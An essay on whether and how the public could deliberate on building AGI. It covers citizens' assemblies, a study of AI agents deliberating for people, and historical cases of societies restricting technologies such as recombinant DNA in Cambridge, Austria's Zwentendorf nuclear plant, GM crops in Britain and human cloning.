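No government or frontier developer is known to have asked a citizens' assembly to consider AGI, and the public alarm of 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this yet. That spring the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public for a day to discuss skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight. The participants were stakeholders rather than people drawn by lot. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they recommended a permanent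 citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. A local assembly may have debated AGI without attracting notice.

### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

An international meeting would be an obvious place to raise such a question. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) presented it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

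The Citizens' Track on AI sent a written submission before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, urging the chairs to make use of the public's desire to join the debate (Davies (2026), *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The campaign launched on the dialogue's second day, at a round table in another part of the city (Connected by Data, 2026). The day after the dialogue ended, it ran a workshop at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on how to link citizen deliberation to later meetings (Davies (2026), *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*).

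The campaign presented a case book of earlier exercises but had no verdict from a global assembly. It also asked for "docking points", the Citizens' Track on AI's term for places in the official process where leaders would hear and consider what citizens' groups had concluded. The chairs' summary listed engagement with many kinds of stakeholder as a recurring theme, but that term also covers companies and lobby groups.

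Since then the campaign has focused on local discussion. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which are shorter and less formal than citizens' assemblies. It hopes to link the results to the international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Its supporters include Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped run the Belgian panel. Such firms have useful experience but also earn money when governments hold more assemblies.

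### Who frames the discussion and who speaks

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who observed the Belgian panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that it gave a democratic appearance to policies that the EU had already chosen and that technology companies had helped to shape. The organisers posed three questions, all based on the assumption that AI would continue to develop, so contesting that assumption was outside the panel's scope. They also stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China.

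The organisers gave no opening lecture on AI, because they thought one would impose a framework on the members, and began with whatever the members thought and felt. Petit and Oleart think this backfired, because demonstrations of 15 AI applications and a reading list that included a book by the president of Microsoft took the lecture's place. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers then worried that members had become too critical, and changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

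Members filled in the second questionnaire after that weekend, so some of the rise in trust from 2.6 to 3.8 may reflect the organisers' choice of speakers. But the organisers can't have steered members completely. Petit and Oleart describe the panel's economic ideas as mostly about attracting private investment and keeping taxes low, yet the members' text also contains the robot tax and the warning that monopolies endanger democracy.

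Audiences tended to move in the direction their speakers would have liked. Belgians and Swiss who had met researchers and business people became more favourable to AI, while people who had listened to Soares became more afraid of it. Both results can hold, since someone can learn that AI is useful in hospitals and also that a superintelligence might be deadly. But they are a good reason to distrust any before-and-after result from an event where one side chose the speakers. An exercise on AGI would need to include both Soares and Narayanan, with enough time for them to answer each other.

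The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that deliberation favors people who are already privileged, because they are the ones who have learned to make the calm, general arguments it rewards. She drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. Some members' reasons may count for less even when everyone is formally equal. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves a common interest.

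Good facilitators can reduce this problem. At EPFL the members did an exercise on inequalities in speaking time, and they rated mutual respect at 10.1 out of 11. A high rating doesn't show that the problem was solved, because people who are used to deferring may be content to do it again. One member of the Belgian panel agreed with a message but abstained from the vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Organisers could test Sanders's objection by publishing how long each member spoke, by education and sex, and whose suggestions were kept in the final text.

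The gap in status is especially wide when the subject is AI and the other speaker is an AI professor. Panel members can't check most of what experts tell them. Two of the Belgians said they knew too little about economics to produce anything finished on the subject. This is a reason to let each side's experts challenge the other's, as courts do. Voters and members of parliament have the same difficulty, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to a panel.

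Deliberation is also slow. The Belgians first met in February 2024, more than two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Swiss met in November 2025, and their report appeared the following February. By then a recommendation about a particular product may be out of date. The question of whether to build superintelligence stays relevant much longer, because the main arguments have changed little since Good's time.

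The most common complaint is that consultation is only for show. At the close of the Belgian panel, an official guaranteed that the members' work would reach the political level, but that only promises delivery of a document. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, thinks that giving such panels real power would be no better. She calls them a "shortcut" in which everyone else is expected to defer blindly to a few unelected people.

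Supporters of deliberative polls have a more modest aim. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* presents the results as a picture of considered public opinion. A panel's verdict is then a piece of evidence, which voters and parliaments may reject after reading the reasons. This answers Lafont's objection but not the complaint that panels are decorative, since evidence is easy to ignore. A government could meet both objections by promising in advance to publish a reply to every recommendation and to hold a parliamentary vote on the main one.

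### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Fewer people would have to defer to others if more could take part in deliberation. But rooms, facilitators and members' time cost money, and a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*. They want language models to prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, while people make all the judgments.

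But even summarising involves some judgment. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A model might fold those 200 into a general heading or drop them, and hardly anyone would notice. The Belgian organisers tested automatic transcripts and summaries, and found that recordings from a laptop in the middle of the table were too poor to rely on, while individual microphones worked very well.

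*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a more radical approach in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for her in a discussion with other people's agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. This could give someone with two jobs a voice in dozens of decisions. Her agent might also discuss material that a company won't show the public, such as the details of a safety test.

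Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. Each person went through three processes in random order. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap between the worst and best processes. That figure comes from a longer questionnaire, and on the simple satisfaction rating agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

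Even the people who spoke for themselves talked to four AI agents, so the experiment has no human assembly for comparison. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would rather have an agent or a discussion with other humans.

The agents also reproduced Sanders's problem in a new form. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents achieved more of their goals when instructed to write at length or be less cooperative. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on four rival models, and agents based on Mistral's had less. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on how well she instructed her agent and which company's model it used. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

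In an earlier test, Anthis and colleagues asked the agents to write an open-ended policy on swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 simulated discussions ended in agreement at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to fixed budgets partly to get some disagreement. People disagree profoundly about AGI, and a simulation that reached agreement in one round would not show that.

Agents can probably replace a lot of form-filling, such as the public comments that regulators collect on proposed rules. It's less clear that they can replace the part of deliberation in which people change their minds. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. An interview and a look at the outcome may therefore be enough to make people reconsider a budget, but may not be enough for a decision that could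 kill them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents only to amplify human input.

A vote on AGI raises a further difficulty because the agents would be made by the companies whose plans were under discussion. A citizen could not easily check whether her agent had argued for a ban as well as it could have argued against one.

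## Whether societies have chosen or refused technologies before

Since the 1970s, societies have made enough collective decisions about technology to disprove the claim that no society can ever refuse a technology somebody wants to build. Many people believe this claim because a single inventor anywhere can defeat a refusal, and if it were true, a vote on AGI would be pointless. Aguirre (2025) takes the opposite view in *Keep the Future Human*, writing that humanity must decide how far to go with AI and in what direction. It is harder to say whether any of the past decisions resembles a decision about AGI.

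### Gene splicing at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

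The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, 153 people attended by invitation, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, and the rest were scientists. They agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biology, issued such guidelines in June 1976.

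People who want scientists to govern a new technology often cite the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which got researchers to put off work they were eager to do. But the organisers chose which dangers to discuss. David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding biological warfare from the agenda, although he thought recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using the technique, so the moratorium was universal only among scientists who worked in the open.

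The scientists also had a reason to act first. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public debate in 1976 over Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June another paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci turned a question of research policy into one of public health by asking what would go down the sewers of a crowded city.

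The city council held two packed hearings. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month pause in the more dangerous experiments and set up a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The pause lasted about six months. Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted a national moratorium, complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

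The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council how he chose the board (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. So he appointed residents, including a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor. He picked the members himself instead of drawing lots, so the board wasn't a mini-public. One member was a sociologist close to Science for the People.

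Cambridge Day reports that the members met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. That is about 35 meetings, compared with three weekends for Belgium's citizens' panel on AI. The members agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and on 7 February 1977 the council made this law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their staff, test altered bacteria for resistance to antibiotics and try to find out whether any of these bacteria were living in workers' intestines. It also banned experiments that needed more containment than P3. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories. The Harvard Crimson reports that Vellucci, who had wanted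 to ban the research altogether, voted for the ordinance.

The board and the Asilomar scientists reached similar conclusions, partly because the board started from guidelines that came out of Asilomar. But the city could have said no, so scientists had to persuade people who gained nothing from the research. Each laboratory's safety committee also had to include a member of the community. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, biologists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work (The Harvard Crimson). David Baltimore was less pleased, because the ordinance forbade some experiments that the NIH allowed. The board didn't ask whether anyone should engineer genes at all, because it considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its remit, and the Asilomar scientists hadn't asked either.

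Cambridge's rules didn't drive the biotechnology industry away. In 1980 Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in the city, discovered that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance, and helped to revive it. Another company tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 suspicious residents. That company later settled in Cambridge, where 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strictest biosafety ordinance in the country made Cambridge unexpectedly friendly to business. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) adds that lenders wanted assurance that a town wouldn't close a factory they had paid for.

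Strict rules may not have attracted anyone by themselves, though. Biogen's scientists insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and some Californian companies looked for lenient towns. It also helped that the feared harm did not appear. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. A permanent ban would have deprived the world of synthetic insulin and many other drugs. But if the bacteria had been deadly, the city would have had to rely on its inspections.

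### A finished nuclear plant that never opened

Austria rejected nuclear power outright after it had already built its first plant. By 1978 the plant was ready to start at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977, and the youth organisation of the governing Social Democrats proposed a referendum.

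On 5 November 1978 Austrians rejected a law that would have let the plant open, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709 (50.5% to 49.5%), according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. If 15,035 people had switched sides, the law would have passed. More than a third of the electorate did not vote and 75,996 people cast invalid ballots, so fewer than a third of eligible voters voted no.

Some voters used the referendum to vote on the government. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who didn't mind nuclear power a reason to oppose it. Kreisky stayed in office and won an election the next year.

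The vote was binding, and on 15 December parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls this the first national ban of its kind. But the House of Austrian History says that Kreisky and the government after him still explored ways to open the Zwentendorf plant. Its owners gave up in March 1985, by which time it had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to the plant's website. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended any remaining plans.

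Voters can therefore stop a project even after investors have spent the money. Austria was also in an unusually good position to refuse, because it didn't need any other country to agree and had other sources of electricity. It had plenty of hydroelectric power, could import electricity, and built a coal-fired station nearby at Dürnrohr. The coal smoke was harmful, but the refusal didn't leave Austrians without power.

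### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. According to *The origins of the debate*, it sponsored a national debate at arm's length, called GM Nation, and promised to take the findings into account. A steering board of supporters, opponents and undecided people oversaw the debate. New Statesman (2003) put the cost at £500,000 and found the scale impressive, but considered the debate flawed as a consultation.

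Six regional debates on GM crops in June were meant to prompt smaller local ones, and between 400 and 700 meetings followed, according to the Open University. Anyone could attend or fill in a feedback form, and about 37,000 forms came back. More than half of the participants said GM crops should not be introduced under any circumstances, according to a BBC report reprinted by the campaign group GMWatch.

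People who attend an evening meeting about crops tend to have strong views already. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the public body behind the debate, conceded that the participants were better informed than average (GMWatch). The organisers had therefore also set up ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, totalling 77 people who hadn't been active in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members researched the subject between meetings.

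The steering board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the issue, which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). The open meetings don't show that understanding caused the scepticism, because people may have learned about GM crops because they were already hostile to them. In the small groups, which provide better evidence, members became more doubtful about most uses of the technology but also more willing to accept that it might help medicine and poorer countries.

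Independent evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI just after the debate. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither. So the forms greatly exaggerated how many Britons were firmly opposed. But 85% of those surveyed also agreed that nobody yet knew enough about the long-term effects on health. Similarly, the debate's official report, as summarised in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), suggested that the general population would prefer to wait for more trials and clearer benefits.

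Many participants thought the government had already made up its mind and suspected that the debate was "only a camouflage", according to the same official report. Michael Meacher, who had lost his job as environment minister that June, later told the Open University that the government hadn't wanted too many people to take part. Losing his job may have influenced his account.

In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers still don't grow GM crops commercially. How much the debate contributed to this is unclear, because supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own brands in response to customers' dislike of them, and field trials had found that two of three GM crops were worse for wildlife than ordinary ones. The refusal also applied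 only to growing the crops, as Britain went on importing GM soya for animal feed.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies have held back. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and governments soon began to outlaw human cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries that ban reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child), or less than a quarter of the world's countries.

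A country without a cloning law may still regulate cloning by other means (Pattinson, 2004). The United States, for example, has no comprehensive national law on cloning, but its Food and Drug Administration says that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds (The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*).

Nearly all governments opposed reproductive cloning, but they failed to agree on a binding treaty because some wanted it to also forbid cloning embryos for research, which others wanted to allow. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence could make the same mistake if they tried to make it address every other complaint about AI.

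Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, points out that scientists had known how to clone human embryos for almost seven years and many countries had never banned making a child from one, yet nobody had announced an attempt. Low demand is probably a large part of the reason. Cloned animals often die young or have serious defects, and infertile couples have safer options. Doctors also have little to gain from trying it and would risk their careers.

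Those professional norms can still fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, against the advice of most of his field. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment harmed or endangered a few children, and other scientists could strengthen the rules afterward, but that might not be possible after a single breach of a ban on superintelligence.

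### Collingridge's dilemma and the timing of a decision

The four decisions came at very different stages. Governments began to forbid human cloning before anyone had tried it, whereas the Zwentendorf plant was ready to be switched on. Deciding early and deciding late both have drawbacks, which *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls the dilemma of control. People know too little about a technology's effects at first, and later find it too entrenched to change easily.

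Cambridge acted early, when its board knew little about altered bacteria. The extra safeguards it required cost little and turned out to be unnecessary. Austrians knew far more about reactors when they made their decision, but they had to write off a whole power plant.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended that people choose options they can correct later, and watch for what makes a technology hard to change, such as large scale, long lead times and competition. The Cambridge ordinance had taken this approach three years earlier. It required a city committee to recommend changes as the federal guidelines developed, and it required the committee's approval for any experiment that the NIH moved to a lower level of containment.

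In late 2026, so many people use chatbots that reversing their spread would be extremely hard. But no business or hospital yet depends on a superintelligence, so a society could still refuse to build one without taking anything away from anyone except investors who expected to profit from it. Refusing will become harder as companies build data centres whose cost only much more powerful systems could recoup.

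Waiting would bring more knowledge, as researchers may learn how to predict what a model will do or find that AGI is less dangerous than Bengio fears. But Collingridge's dilemma assumes that late control is difficult but still possible. People who had lost control of a superintelligence couldn't abandon it as Austria abandoned its reactor. If that risk is real, the public has to decide before the evidence is complete, much as Cambridge did.

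An early refusal can be hard to reverse, although its supporters usually say that people can reverse it later. After Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, the owners sold the fuel, the trained staff found other jobs, and opposition to nuclear power became part of how many Austrians saw their country. By the 1990s, a government that wanted to reopen the question would have had few voters on its side, whatever engineers had learned about safety since the vote. A law against superintelligence could avoid some of this by setting a date for parliament to vote on it again and funding safety research until then.

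### How AGI compares with the earlier cases

| | Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Zwentendorf | GM crops in Britain | Human cloning | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Laboratories in a crowded city | One large building | Fields and food | Little until a birth | Visible data centres, hidden training |
| Developers | Two universities at first | One company | A few seed companies | Any skilled fertility laboratory | A handful of leading companies |
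| Commercial value | Unproven in 1976 | Moderate | Moderate | Small | Very large |
| Military value | Potentially large | Little | Little | Little | Very large |
| Checking compliance | Inspect laboratories | Look at the plant | Test crops | Test a child's DNA | Count chips, then find out what they are doing |
| Cost of delay | Months of research | Other sources of electricity | Some lost farm income | Few people affected | Possibly many lives |

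AGI is easier to control than some of these technologies in one respect. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a handful of massive private companies racing to develop it, whereas hundreds of fertility laboratories could in principle attempt cloning. A frontier developer also needs chips that only a few factories can make and a data centre that is about as hard to hide as a power plant. Inspectors could therefore find where companies might train a superintelligence.

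It would be harder to find out what the chips inside a data centre were being used for. A running reactor gives off heat, and a field of GM maize contains the altered gene, but the same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and train a more powerful model in the afternoon. Better algorithms would add to the difficulty by letting a developer do more with fewer chips.

The comparison with cloning fails because there was little demand for cloning. Governments gave up hardly anything when they banned it, and no army wanted clones. Lazar and Pascal need only one example to show that technology isn't inevitable, and cloning is enough for that, but it is little evidence of whether people can resist a machine that might earn trillions of dollars.

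Austria and Britain are poor models for a different reason. Each could keep a technology off its own territory while other countries went ahead, and that kept out most of the risks its voters cared about. If Austria alone refused AGI, a superintelligence built in California would threaten Vienna as much as San Francisco. An American refusal would reduce the risk more, because most of the leading developers are there, but China could still go ahead.

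Asilomar is likely to be the precedent that appeals most to AI researchers, because it let scientists write their own rules. Paul Berg, who helped organize it, doubted that it would work for other controversies. He thought it had succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before opponents became entrenched, and that economic self-interest would ruin such a meeting. Some AI researchers did raise the alarm themselves, but nearly everyone who could attend a similar meeting on AGI now has a financial interest through an employer or shares.

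Technologies with military value are the hardest to refuse, and biological weapons are a discouraging example. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept developing weapons in secret. The convention had no inspectors, so a treaty on AGI would need to be much stricter.

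Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that many past warnings about technology were wrong, but that nuclear weapons were real and the world treats them very differently from the internet, according to openparliament.ca. Only nine countries have them, though generals badly want them and far more countries could build them. The number has stayed low partly because inspectors check whether other countries are diverting nuclear material. But the first nuclear powers built their bombs before they asked others to hold back, and the public had no part in the decision to build them.

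Societies would also give up more by delaying AGI than they did in any of the other cases. British farmers could do without GM maize, and Austria could burn coal, but there may be no substitute for AGI if it could find cures that people can't. None of the four cases involved turning down a technology that was expected to bring so much money, military power and medical progress at once.

### Which refusals people remember

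Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a range of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many had thought them inevitable. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases, but he says many need much more investigation. Engineers may have dropped some of these technologies because they didn't work, rather than out of restraint.

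Even 160 genuine refusals wouldn't show how often refusal works. The success rate would be 50% if societies had seriously tried to refuse a technology 320 times, but only 5% if they had tried 3,200 times. Nobody has counted the attempts, and failures are easy to overlook. Histories of technology restraint mention Austria's vote against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant far more often than Cincinnati's failed vote to require speed limiters in cars. Few people outside Austria would remember the Zwentendorf vote either if 15,035 voters had switched sides.

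The bias can also run the other way, because some successful refusals leave no record. A company that drops an idea because its lawyers expect a ban usually doesn't announce it. Other refusals look like failures only because people expected them to be permanent. The moratorium that Berg and his colleagues requested lasted about seven months, and then the experiments resumed. It succeeded, because by then scientists had agreed on how to contain the experiments. The Superintelligence Statement similarly calls for a prohibition that ends when its conditions are met, although meeting them could take much longer than seven months.
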